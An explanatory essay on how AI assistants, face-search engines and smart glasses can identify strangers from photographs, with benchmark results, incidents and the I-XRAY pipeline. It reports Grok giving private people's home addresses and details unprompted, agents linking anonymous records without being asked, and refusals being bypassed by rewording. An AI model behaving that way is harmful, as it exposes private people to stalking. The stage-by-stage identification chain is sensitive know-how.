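Whether the fourth step is allowed depends on how each company words its rule. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse requests to identify a person "based on an image", which covers a race number as well as a face. Anthropic's 2024 instruction to respond as if face-blind may not cover the number, since a face-blind person can read it. By analogy with OpenAI's rule for voices, an assistant could probably read out a name printed on the runner's shirt. Using the race number to find a name on another website is a harder case, which the companies' published rules don't settle.

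Even the strict reading protects this runner very little. The spectator can read the number himself and type it into the results page, so a refusal delays him by about a minute. The strict reading would protect her more if the picture showed no banner and he didn't know which race it was, because he couldn't easily find her name without the assistant.

The name could also be wrong. Runners sometimes give their places to friends, and the results page would then list someone who did not run.

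For the last step, OpenAI separately tests whether its models refuse requests for personal data. On the standard set, o3 scored 1.00 in both the "highly sensitive" and "extremely sensitive" categories, and o1 scored 0.96 and 0.98. The system card doesn't define the categories, so it is unclear whether a runner's home address belongs in either.

### What search adds

With web search, an assistant can name someone it has never learned about, provided that it finds a clue worth looking up.

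Some assistants can also search with the picture itself. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) describes a system with a tool that takes an image and returns similar images, the names of things recognised in it, and related captions and web pages. The model is meant to use the tool when a question depends on an unknown landmark, logo or public figure, and can then check the result with a text search. In an example from *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), the system found pictures matching half of a news image, identified the television presenter Don Lemon, and opened supporting web pages before answering.

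An image search of this kind works best when the same picture, or a very similar one, is already online beside a name. The passenger's new snapshot isn't online, so a search for copies of it should find nothing. A portrait copied from a dating profile is riskier, because it may also appear with a full name on an employer's website.

Image search also makes it harder to tell whether the face was used to identify someone. A search tool might match the whole picture, or it might compare faces, as face-search engines do. The assistant's maker could truthfully say that its model doesn't recognise faces while relying on a tool that does. A ban on identifying people by their faces therefore has to cover the tools as well as the model.

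The best measurements of identification by search come from text and records. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked language-model agents to re-identify people in the Netflix Prize data, a collection of film ratings released without names. In the version with the least information about each person, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. In another test, the agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked, much as the Be My Eyes app once gave Redmond a name unprompted.

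*Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes another system that linked pseudonymous accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. It found up to 55% of the true links, with 90% of its reported links correct. People who write on a forum for years leave far more clues than a woman who appears in one photograph, so neither figure is a good estimate of the passenger's chances of being identified.

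### What models infer from ordinary photographs

Research on photographs mostly measures how well models infer facts about a person, such as occupation or home district. Enough of these facts together can produce the short list in the hospital example, even though none of them is a name.

An early study, *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024), used pictures from Reddit that mostly didn't show people. One showed a student's room with a Green Bay Packers flag, and GPT-4V inferred that the occupant probably lived in Wisconsin. The researchers tested seven models on 554 labels for traits such as age, income, education and location, and the best model got 77.6% right. When GPT-4V could enlarge parts of a picture, its accuracy on precise location rose from 59.2% to 65.8%.

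Those scores cover only facts that a person could guess from the pictures, because human annotators made the labels by looking at them and the researchers dropped any label that the poster's own comments contradicted. Of the 554 labels, 128 were the poster's sex, which a model could often get right by chance. The models were about 480 times faster than the annotators and 117 times cheaper, so someone could run them on thousands of strangers' pictures.

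Some models refused plain questions up to 54.5% of the time, but rewording the request got past the refusals. OpenAI's rule against ungrounded inferences wouldn't clearly apply either, because the flag is some evidence for Wisconsin.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, used ten photographs of each person instead of one. The 251 volunteers described themselves on 12 traits, including income, daily routine and personality type. A system combining several models beat human analysts by 15% on the more abstract traits, and took about 3.5 minutes per person, compared with 11.5 for the humans. But the volunteers had chosen pictures that subtly reflected those traits, and some had substituted similar pictures from the web. The photographs people ordinarily post may reveal less.

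Guesses about where a photograph was taken are easier to judge as right or wrong. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4V usually couldn't locate a picture more precisely than the city, and said this reduced the risk to people who didn't want to be found. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes, and asked 13 models for the address. They compared the answers with those of 268 people who had little experience of the task but could search the internet.

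| | Gave a usable answer (%) | Median error (km) | Within 564 metres (% of all photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99.1 | 37.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5 | 4.6 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 4.4 | 17.4 |
| o3 | 80.8 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 15.6 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The 564-metre limit comes from California's privacy law, which treats a location that precise as sensitive. A circle of that radius covers one square kilometre, which in a suburb can contain a thousand homes, so a success in this test does not by itself reveal an address. GPT-4o's low score in the last column is due more to how seldom it gave a usable answer than to inability, since nearly half of the answers it did give were within the limit.

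The models did best with people in public places, worse with homes, worse still with people at home, and worst with reflections. Luo and colleagues included reflections because a stalker had found a Japanese singer's address from the reflection in her eyes, a case reported in 2019.

Tools seem to improve these guesses. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization* reports that o3's median error fell to 1.09 km when it could search the web and enlarge parts of the image. That test used different pictures, of people at private homes across the United States, so the improvement over 5.5 km may not be due to the tools alone. Most of these models are more than a year old, and the strongest assistants of 2026 are probably more accurate.

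A person's posts can reveal more together than any one of them does. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, created 50 fictional users with 1,569 images and hid clues to their homes, jobs and habits in ordinary posts. For 63.4% of the exposed facts, a system had to combine several posts. The researchers scored each system by how precisely it inferred a fact and how sensitive that fact was:

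$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j g_j s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Here *g* runs from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a fully precise one, and *s* is the sensitivity of the fact, from 1 to 5. In an invented example, a user has exposed her home (*s* = 5) and her favourite team (*s* = 1). A system that finds only her district (*g* = 0.6) but gets the team right scores (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67. One that finds her exact address but gets the team wrong scores 5/6, or 0.83. The second system is the greater threat to her, but counting right answers would rank the first higher.

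The best system, which formed guesses and then looked for evidence in other posts, scored 0.55, compared with 0.44 for a single agent. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers had planted the clues, so the scores are weak evidence of how often real users expose themselves through their posts.

Connecting documents and pictures to the right person is a separate ability. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on 40 fictional people and found that 60% of widely used models could link such evidence, with accuracy of up to 80%. But faces were among the links, so the result doesn't show how well the models would do without them. The researchers also gave the models all the evidence, whereas the passenger would have to find it.

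### When assistants exposed real people

On 29 November 2025, a user of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok where a picture of a front lawn with an unusual mailbox had been taken. Grok named the owner, Dave Portnoy, founder of the media company Barstool Sports, and gave what appeared to be his home address. More than 1.3 million people had seen the reply when Wilkins reported it in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*.

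This case is poor evidence that Grok can name a stranger from a photograph, because Portnoy is a public figure who had posted the picture himself and written that it showed his home. Grok may have taken his name from the post and the address from the web, without using the mailbox. SAN's *Want to know where Barstool founder Dave Portnoy lives?* raises the question of how X's rules against doxxing, or publishing someone's private details, apply when the company's chatbot does it.

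The clearest evidence about private people comes from a test that started with names. For *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Dupré and her colleagues at Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, often adding only the word "address". Grok gave a correct current home address in ten cases, an old one in seven and a correct workplace address in four. It flatly declined only once. In about a dozen cases it gave details of other people, which could send a stalker to the wrong home. It also provided telephone numbers and relatives' names without being asked.

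ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests. The terms of service of xAI, Grok's maker, forbid using it to violate a person's privacy, but the company's list of harmful requests the model should reject didn't specifically include stalking or requests for personal information. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classified the disclosures as harm that had already happened.

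A third case fits neither group neatly. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, Grok publicly gave an adult performer's legal name and birthdate, which she had worked to keep private, although nobody had asked for them. The entry dates the case to 19 February 2026 and records her report that impersonation accounts followed. It isn't clear whether a picture was involved, but a stage name would have been enough to identify her, and a ban on recognising faces wouldn't have helped her.

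### Refusing by method or by outcome

A company could forbid its assistant from using a face to find a name, or it could forbid the assistant from naming a private person in a photograph by any method.

A rule against recognising faces is easier to state and, with blurring, to enforce, because nobody has to decide who is private. But users also lose harmless uses of the face, and Azure's customers can't switch the blurring off, according to a reply on Microsoft's support forum, *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred*. The rule also doesn't stop someone from identifying the runner by her race number.

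A rule based on how an assistant identifies people is hard to check when faces aren't blurred. If the assistant correctly names someone in a photograph, its maker may not be able to tell whether it used the face or, as in the tests by Bao and colleagues, the scene.

The rule by outcome is closer to what a private person cares about, since it makes no difference to the runner whether a stranger found her through her face or her number. Sherman (2026) makes a related argument about addresses in *Dear Chatbots*, urging chatbot companies not to fuel doxxing with information from data brokers, the firms that collect and sell personal records. Dupré concedes the usual reply, that the records are already online, but points out that the databases are crowded and hard to use, while Grok quickly combined them with social media profiles and workplace websites. That seems right to me for private people,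 because much of their protection came from how hard they were to find.

The outcome-based rule would require the assistant to judge whether a person is private, which is difficult when the person is a local teacher or a man in a viral video. The assistant would also have to refuse some ordinary work. For example, a race organiser may want to sort 5,000 photographs by race number so that runners can find their own, but this produces the list of names and pictures that the rule forbids.

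Current models are not good at such judgements. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents share images only when appropriate. When sharing was inappropriate, GPT-4o disclosed visual information 90.4% of the time and GPT-5 56.9%. Luo and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to stop models from revealing locations. Written instructions blocked harmless questions and let risky ones through, and a separate safety filter, Llama Guard 4, consistently classified the requests as safe.

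A company could combine the rules by blocking private people's home addresses, however they are found, and allowing names from numbers or badges only when the user has a plausible reason. But the organiser and the spectator may upload the same photograph and ask the same question, and the assistant has little besides their word to tell them apart.

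## How face-search engines find a person

A face-search engine can find the woman on the train even if her photograph shows no badge, race number or street sign, because it searches with the face itself. On PimEyes, which anyone can use, the passenger would upload his snapshot and tick a few boxes to accept the terms. Seconds later he would get a page of similar faces, each with a link to where it appears online. The German news site Netzpolitik describes this process in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("a ban that nobody enforces") and finds that the core of the service has changed little since 2020.

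### From web pages to search results

A face-search engine builds its gallery of faces before anyone searches, and it doesn't need anyone's name to do so. A program called a crawler visits web pages and downloads their pictures, keeping the address of each page. Other software detects the faces in each picture and computes an embedding for each one. A wedding photograph with forty guests can add forty faces to the gallery, including those of guests who have never posted a picture of themselves.

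PimEyes advertised more than 10 billion images on its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, in August 2026. If each image contains one face and each embedding takes 2 kilobytes, the embeddings take up about 20 terabytes, which fits on one or two large hard drives.

Searching them quickly is harder. ROC (2025), a face-recognition company, reports that its software searched 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware in a US government test. At that rate, searching 10 billion records would take about 20 minutes, but PimEyes promises results in under five seconds.

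An engine can close this gap by splitting the gallery among many computers and by building an index. One common kind of index sorts the embeddings into groups of similar faces in advance and stores an average for each group. Suppose an engine sorts 10 billion faces into 100,000 groups of 100,000. It compares the new face with the 100,000 averages, then with the million faces in the ten closest groups. That makes 1.1 million comparisons instead of 10 billion, but the engine misses any picture of the right person that is in a group it skipped. PimEyes may use a different method, but any shortcut of this kind gives up some accuracy for speed.

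The engine then returns the closest matching faces and the web pages they appear on, usually without a name. The passenger might get a school's staff page, an album from a charity run, a wedding photographer's portfolio, and a page about a different woman in Canada. He has to open the pages, read the name under the staff portrait, and work out that the Canadian is someone else. If the album were the only correct result, he would still have to look up her race number in the race results to find her name.

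FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search* scores each result out of 100 and labels 90 or more a "certain match", 83 to 89 "confident", 70 to 82 "uncertain" and 50 to 69 "weak". The same page warns that many unrelated people look alike and that nobody should rely on a face search alone, which is good advice but hard to reconcile with calling any match certain.

### Who can search, and what it costs

PimEyes has a free basic version, according to Michigan Public (2023), and charges for more. FaceCheck.ID is also open to anyone and sells credits. The passenger couldn't buy Clearview AI's service because the company's terms of service (Clearview AI, 2024) restrict its resellers to government agencies, including police forces, intelligence services and public defenders.

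Clearview's prices vary by contract. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records a $9.2 million contract with the investigative arm of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The latest figure for Clearview's gallery comes from the company's own description on Biometric Update. The available sources for FaceCheck.ID's gallery and prices are weaker. They are Anakin AI's *FaceCheck.ID Review* and TechShark's directory entry *FaceCheck ID*.

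| | PimEyes | Clearview AI | FaceCheck.ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can search | Anyone | Government agencies | Anyone |
| Price | €32.90 a month in Germany for up to 75 searches a day (2026) | By contract, such as ICE's for $9.2 million (September 2025) | $597 in cryptocurrency for 10,000 credits (undated) |
| Claimed gallery | Over 10 billion images (August 2026) | Over 70 billion images (2026) | Over 793 million faces (undated) |

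Searches on the German PimEyes plan cost about one and a half cents each if a subscriber uses all of them. The most expensive plan, with unlimited searches and a more thorough "deep search", cost about $300 a month when a journalist tried the service for GZERO's *Your face is all over the internet*.

The gallery sizes are the companies' own claims or other people's reports of them. They are hard to compare, because some count images and others count faces, and they go out of date quickly. Tools for Humans' *PimEyes review* (2023), updated in March 2026, still listed 3.5 billion images for PimEyes. Five months later, the company's page claimed nearly three times as many. Clearview had 3 billion images in March 2020, according to Fortune (2020), and 50 billion by June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*.

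Seventy billion images is more than eight for every person alive, though some people appear in far more than others. Clearview told investors that it hoped to make "almost everyone in the world" identifiable, and court records show that it tried to buy social security numbers and email addresses while building its database, as 404 Media reported.

The source of the pictures matters as much as their number. Clearview collected pictures from sites including Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. Tools for Humans advises anyone who wants social media coverage to skip PimEyes. A woman whose only pictures are on social media is therefore probably easier for the police to find than for the passenger. Both could find a woman whose portrait is on her employer's website.

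### How false matches grow with the gallery

Two short formulas show how quickly false matches grow with the gallery. Suppose the gallery holds *N* faces of other people, and the false match rate for each comparison is *f*. The expected number of false matches in one search is

$$N \times f$$

Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, all *N* avoid one with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance of at least one false match is

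$$1 - (1-f)^N$$

For a gallery of one billion faces, this gives:

| False match rate per comparison | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| One in a billion | 1 | 63% |
| One in 100 billion | 0.01 | 1% |

An error rate of one in a million would be excellent at a border gate, which makes one comparison per traveller, but at that rate a search of this size would be almost useless unless something else narrowed the results. US immigration agents also already search galleries this large, using a phone app that checks government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

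Real comparisons are not independent. If a lookalike has ten pictures in the gallery, a photograph that matches one of them will often match the others. If false matches always came in groups of ten but still averaged one per search, the chance of getting at least one in a search would be just under 10% instead of 63%. The expected number, *N* × *f*, is the same whether or not the comparisons are independent, so it is the safer figure to use.

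The false match rate also differs between demographic groups. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) cites US government tests in which false identification rates differed by a factor of ten or even a hundred. A threshold that gives one false match per search on average could give far more for someone from a group with a high rate.

False matches also become more convincing as the gallery grows. According to the research review in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), the wrong people's similarity scores rise with gallery size, while the right person's stay about the same. The passenger, who saw the woman once across a carriage, would be choosing between her and the closest lookalikes among billions of pictures.

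### What the government tests measure

The best public evidence on accuracy comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests companies' algorithms on photographs that the public can't obtain. The main collection described in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) has 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people.

In results from early 2025, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.07% when searching police portraits of 12 million people, according to Biometric Update. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) reports that the French company IDEMIA has since claimed first place in all the police-portrait tests. The best error rate is therefore probably now 0.07% or lower.

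That error rate is the share of searches that miss a person who is in the gallery. NIST compares algorithms at a threshold where three in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery return a false match, as Biometric Update explained in 2024. In 10,000 searches of each kind, NEC's algorithm would therefore miss about 7 people who were in the gallery and return a false match for about 30 who weren't.

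These results would not carry over to a gallery the size of PimEyes'. If comparisons are independent, a 0.3% chance of a false match in a search of 12 million people implies a false match rate of about one in 4 billion per comparison. At the same threshold, a search of 10 billion faces would produce 2.5 false matches on average, and about 92% of searches would produce at least one. An operator could raise the threshold, but would then miss more true matches. These estimates are rough because web pictures differ from police portraits and a web gallery may hold many pictures of one person.

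Snapshots make the problem worse. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to excellent portraits of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. In 2021, NIST removed some images that shouldn't have been in the test, and every algorithm's miss rate fell. The removed images included profile views, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the person. Removing them made sense for a test of portraits, but web crawlers collect these kinds of pictures.

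A face photographed across a train carriage may also be small or blurred, and *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes two standard tests that use low-quality images as "far from being solved". The passenger can improve his chances by taking several pictures, because PimEyes accepts up to five in one search.

PimEyes' own accuracy figures are of little help, because its home page gives 99.5% in one place and 98% in another and defines neither. In March 2023, a writer for Dataconomy (2023) searched for himself and found that only one of 17 results showed him. Michigan Public also describes results that showed unrelated people. PimEyes can, however, match side profiles and partly covered faces, according to TRT World's *How a scarily accurate face recognition tool can cause privacy concerns*. These reports are compatible, because a search can return mostly other people and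 still find the right person, which is enough for a stalker who is willing to open every link.

### What people have used face search for

Cher Scarlett, a computer engineer, searched for herself on PimEyes in 2022 and found explicit photographs she hadn't known were online. PimEyes advertises this kind of use, and it can be valuable, since people can't ask a website to remove a picture they don't know is there. But anyone else with a picture of her face could have found the photographs the same way. Scarlett paid for the most expensive plan, at $299.99 a month, to hide them from the results. "The only reason I need PimEyes is because PimEyes exists," she wrote, and called this extortion. The owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, rejected the accusation and said the company had refunded her.

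Other people have used PimEyes to identify someone else. According to Netzpolitik, journalists used it to find Daniela Klette, a former member of the West German militant group Red Army Faction. One user described in ITV's *This face recognition search engine is creepily accurate* identified people who had harassed them. Another used it to identify women in pornography and to look for explicit photographs of his Facebook friends.

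The harm is clearest for the women in this last case. They may have used stage names to keep this work separate from the rest of their lives, and one ordinary portrait with a name attached is enough to connect the two. A user can also start with someone they know and search for hidden pictures of that person, as with the Facebook friends. A rule against naming strangers would not protect the person pictured, because the user already has the name.

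Some people identify strangers only for entertainment. According to Entrepreneur, a TikTok user combined PimEyes with other tools to identify a camera operator at a Taylor Swift concert, then revealed his full name and Instagram profile in a video that more than two million people watched. The operator had only been working in public. Kashmir Hill told Michigan Public that if everyone used face search, someone who bumped into a stranger on a train could end up being named in nasty posts.

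How often people use PimEyes for stalking is unknown. In 2022, the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to Britain's data protection regulator that PimEyes makes stalking easier. Makologics, a technology site, puts the service's use at about 118,000 searches a day, but that figure doesn't show how many were for strangers. A victim may never learn that someone found her through a face search, so known cases probably understate the problem.

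Clearview's users have different aims and far more power over the people they find. American police had made about 2 million searches by June 2024. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database* reports that Ukraine has used the service to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers, but includes no check on how many of those identifications were correct.

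A wrong search result can spread into government records. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* reports that some Clearview results in the case of a man named Sant showed a different man and his family, and that those pictures were then linked to Sant in internal U.S. Homeland Security databases. A search result is only a possible match that someone should check, but once an agency stores it under a name, the next official may treat it as fact, and the family in the pictures has no obvious way to find out.

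Uploading a photograph is itself a risk, because the service receives a picture of someone who hasn't agreed to it. PimEyes promises never to store uploaded pictures, but outsiders can't easily verify this. When Indicator, a publication for online investigators, asked nine face-search services who runs them and how they handle uploads, only four replied, including PimEyes. Stored pictures can leak, as happened at ClarityCheck, which is a people-finder service rather than a face-search engine. Arntz (2026) reports in *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* that a researcher found an exposed ClarityCheck database of 9 million images.

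### The rule that users search only for themselves

PimEyes once advertised that people could search for anyone's face, but later changed its rule to allow only searches for oneself, according to ID Tech Wire. In Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ‘ethical use’ of facial recognition search site* (May 2022), Gobronidze described a slightly looser rule that would also allow searches for people who have consented.

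In 2021, CNN found that PimEyes had no mechanism to enforce the rule (*Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*, reprinted by ABC 17 News). PimEyes knew that people were using the site to try to identify rioters at the US Capitol. It said this broke its terms but was unavoidable because it couldn't verify who was searching for a face.

That defence is weak. PimEyes could ask the user for a live selfie and compare it with the uploaded photograph, which is ordinary verification and much easier than the search it already performs. Some people would get around the check, and it would block a user who had a friend's permission, but it would stop the passenger on the train. PimEyes would also lose customers. Hardly anyone needs to search for their own face 75 times a day, and on its home page the company offers "high-volume" searching to lawyers and private investigators, who rarely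 need to search for themselves.

FaceCheck.ID openly offers searches for other people, inviting visitors to "find people online by photo", especially dates and business contacts who might be criminals. It forbids using the results for decisions about jobs, tenants, credit or insurance, but an employer could ignore this and reject an applicant without mentioning the search.

### Blocking searches for children

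In October 2023, PimEyes began to block searches for children's faces. This requires software to estimate the age of the person in the uploaded picture, and such estimates are least reliable near the age limit. A block aimed at under-18s will wrongly stop searches for some young adults and allow searches for some sixteen-year-olds, who may be at greater risk from a stalker than small children are.

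A block on searches also doesn't by itself keep children's pictures out of the gallery. If they are still there, a search with an adult's face could return her school photographs. FaceCheck.ID says its software is trained not to index children's faces at all. This is better in principle because pictures that never enter the gallery can't appear in any search. Neither company's home page gives an error rate for its method.

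### Opting out

Someone who doesn't want strangers to find her can ask PimEyes to remove her face from its results. According to Entrepreneur, she has to send a photograph of herself and proof of identity. Otherwise, anyone could have somebody else's face removed. But PimEyes doesn't require identification from people who want to search for a face.

In 2022, the free forms were hard to find. CPO Magazine noted that the form for removing single images appeared only in the privacy policy, while the site steered people towards plans costing $89.99 to $299.99 a month. By August 2026, the opt-out was easier to find because the home page linked to it in the main menu.

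The removal may not last. Scarlett received an email confirming that PimEyes had removed results with her face, but about a month later journalists found her explicit photographs in the results again. According to TRT World, the opt-out covers only pictures that PimEyes has already indexed, so a person has to keep applying as new ones appear. Woodrow Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science, compared this to whack-a-mole.

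A company could make an opt-out permanent by keeping an embedding of each person who has opted out and hiding every result that comes close to it. It would then have to store biometric data about the people who least want it to, and it would hide some lookalikes and miss some poor photographs of the people who opted out. Biometric Update reported in 2024 that FaceCheck.ID instead deletes the photograph a person uploads for removal, along with the matching pictures. That keeps less data about the person, but probably leaves the service unable to recognise them when its crawler finds the next picture.

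People who opt out of PimEyes can also no longer search for themselves, according to DeleteMe, a company that sells help with removing personal data. So a woman in Scarlett's position can't use PimEyes to check whether her pictures have come back. And opting out of one service doesn't affect the others, or the web pages they all collect pictures from.

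## How smart glasses were used to identify strangers

On PimEyes, the passenger on the train has to upload his snapshot, open the links and read the pages himself. In September 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, released a video of I-XRAY, a system that automated these steps using a method that was mostly thirteen years old. It used footage from camera glasses to find a stranger's name, and sometimes a home address, and displayed the results on a phone.

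### The Carnegie Mellon experiments

*Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2014) describes three experiments first presented in 2011.

In the first, they tried to identify people on a dating site whose members used pseudonyms. They collected public Facebook profile pictures of people who seemed to live in the same city, and used commercial software to compare about 111,000 Facebook faces with those in the dating profiles. Human graders then looked at the best-scoring pair for each profile. For 610 of the 5,818 dating profiles (10.5%), most graders thought the two pictures probably or definitely showed the same person. Requiring two-thirds of the graders to agree reduced the number to 369 (6.3%). The researchers had no real names to check against, so some of these matches may have been lookalikes.

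The second experiment is closer to what the passenger wants to do. The researchers invited passers-by in a college building to sit in front of a webcam and took three pictures of each. While the participants filled in a survey, software compared their pictures with 353,234 faces from profiles in the college's Facebook network and listed the ten best candidates. This took 2.9 seconds on average. For 29 of the 93 participants (31%), three graders all agreed that one of the candidates was the right person. In a separate check with a smaller gallery, a third of the participants recognised themselves in the list.

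A stranger with a camera in the street would probably have identified a smaller share of people, because the participants sat still and faced the webcam, and 92% of them were students at the college whose network supplied the gallery. But about a tenth of the participants said they weren't in the network, which lowered the identification rate. The software found one man in a photograph on a friend's profile, though he had predicted that his privacy settings would hide him.

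In the third experiment, the researchers used the matched profiles to infer more about the people they had identified. Eighteen of these people answered a follow-up survey. The researchers had correctly guessed about three-quarters of their listed interests. For five of the eighteen, they had also guessed the first five digits of the Social Security number within four attempts.

Acquisti and colleagues also built an iPhone app that photographed a person, found the best-matching profile, looked up the name on people-search sites and displayed the name and predicted number over the person's face. The app was only a demonstration, and if a people-search site listed several people with the same name, it picked one in the state where the phone was. But its stages were much the same as I-XRAY's, and they expected that cheap cameras in glasses would eventually remove the need for anyone to pose.

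### Google Glass and NameTag

Google launched camera glasses called Glass in 2013. According to Acquisti and colleagues, developers at a hackathon soon made a face-recognition app for them, and Google banned such apps from its Glass store.

The company FacialNetwork went ahead with another app, NameTag, anyway. The Washington Times (2014) reported that it would let a wearer glance at someone and instantly see that person's name, occupation and social media profiles, and that people who objected would have to opt out. The app needed glasses that their owners had modified to get around Google's ban, according to The Hill's *Sen. Franken has ‘deep concern’ about Google Glass app NameTag*. Senator Al Franken asked the company to delay the launch until there were best practices for the technology. Android Central's *Sen. Franken's fear of Google Glass facial recognition app is premature* judged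 that NameTag was nowhere near ready.

That September, FacialNetwork (2014) released a video in which the app matched 20 faces out of 20, and claimed that results now took less than a second. This is weak evidence, because a company can choose which faces to put in its own video. The company also disclosed that Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter. For a small company, a dispute with Facebook may have been a bigger problem than Google's ban, since an app like this is only as useful as its gallery and Facebook's members had uploaded more than 250 billion photographs. (Meta's unreleased face-recognition code, also called NameTag, is a separate system.)

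Ten years later, PimEyes sold access to a gallery of faces, so nobody had to build one. Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future* puts the cost of the students' glasses at $300 and the search engine at about $30 a month.

### From a glance to an address

*I-XRAY* (Nguyen and Ardayfio, 2024), a document the pair published with their video, lists the technologies they combined. *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn’t hard* (The Star, 2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, adds the livestream and the face detector to that list.

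| Stage | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | The scene in front of the wearer | Live video, sent through Instagram |
| Face detection on a computer | The live video | A still picture of a face |
| PimEyes | The picture of the face | Links to pages where the face appears |
| Language model | The text of those pages | A likely name, occupation and other details |
| People-search site | The name | Home address, telephone number and relatives |
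| Phone app | All of these results | A profile that the wearer can read on the spot |

If the people-search site returned the right telephone number, one more lookup could reveal the first and last digits of the person's Social Security number.

Kashif Hoda was waiting for a train near Harvard Square when Nguyen, wearing the glasses, asked him for directions. A few minutes later Nguyen came back and asked whether Hoda was the person working on issues affecting Muslims in India. Hoda worked in biotechnology but had once written about marginalised communities there as a journalist, so he was surprised but not suspicious when Nguyen said he had read his work. The train doors closed before Hoda could ask how Nguyen had recognised him, according to WBUR's *Dox Glasses* (2025). Hoda found out a month later, when a friend told him he was in a viral video.

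Hoda had published articles, so he was a semi-private individual and probably easier to find than the woman on the train. But he had no more reason than she did to expect a stranger on a platform to know his past work.

### Which stages the chain needed

PimEyes matched the face, and the language model then received text from web pages. Nobody asked the model to recognise a face, so blurring the picture, training the model to decline "who is this?" or instructing it to act as if face-blind would not have stopped I-XRAY. Context's *Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?* reports that the students used ChatGPT, a year after OpenAI introduced refusals to identify people in images.

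OpenAI could train a model to refuse the text request too, but that would be hard to do well. Librarians and journalists routinely work out whom a set of web pages is about, and the pages don't show that the search began with a stranger's face. A request for a private person's home address is easier to recognise as risky, but refusing it would have made little difference here because anyone can type a name into a people-search site.

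I-XRAY would also have worked without the glasses. Nguyen and Ardayfio write that any hidden camera or discreet phone picture would have the same effect, and that I-XRAY would be "just as dangerous" if smart glasses didn't exist. That slightly overstates the case, because a woman on a train has a chance to notice and object when a man points his phone at her face. With the glasses, he can get a clear frontal picture by asking her for directions.

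The livestream and the face detector saved time, but the students could have identified strangers without them. A wearer can take a photograph, send it from a phone, and crop the face by hand.

The face search was much harder to replace. Without it, the students would have had a picture of a stranger but no web page to get information from. Belanger reports in *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds* that the system failed on Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, because he had opted out of PimEyes. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the system's dependence on face search.

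Without PimEyes, the system would probably still have worked, but less well. The students had also tried other face-search engines and found PimEyes the most accurate for a wide range of people. Without any public face-search engine, they would have had to download a gallery of faces first, as the Carnegie Mellon researchers did. That is feasible for one college, but hardly for everyone who might pass through a railway station.

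Without the language model, the wearer would have to read the pages himself, as other PimEyes customers do, which would take longer. The delay matters a lot to someone who wants to greet a stranger by name before her train arrives, but very little to someone willing to look for her address that evening. Automatic reading also makes it practical to look up many people in a row. Without the phone app, the wearer might not see the results until he got back to his computer.

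Removing the people-search sites would have protected people's addresses but not their names. Protecting addresses probably matters most for someone with a stalker, but Nguyen didn't need Hoda's address to pose as an admirer of his work.

### How often it worked

Ardayfio said the glasses had identified "dozens of people including Harvard students, without them ever knowing", according to Nassar-Smith (2024), in *Harvard Students Connect Meta Ray-Bans to PimEyes Face Search, Provoking Privacy Concerns*. PetaPixel's *These Meta Smart Glasses Reveal a Person’s Private Details* makes the weaker claim that the students tried the system on dozens of classmates and succeeded multiple times.

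The students told the *New York Times* that the system worked on about a third of the people they tested. At that rate, they would have identified about eight people if they tested only 24, and would have had to test about 72 or more to identify at least 24.

Reports of how long the process took also vary. In the video, the information seems to arrive within seconds. The students told the newspaper that it took a minute and a half, and Context reports just under two minutes to get a name. The students estimated that a company with full control of the camera feed and the database could do it in ten seconds.

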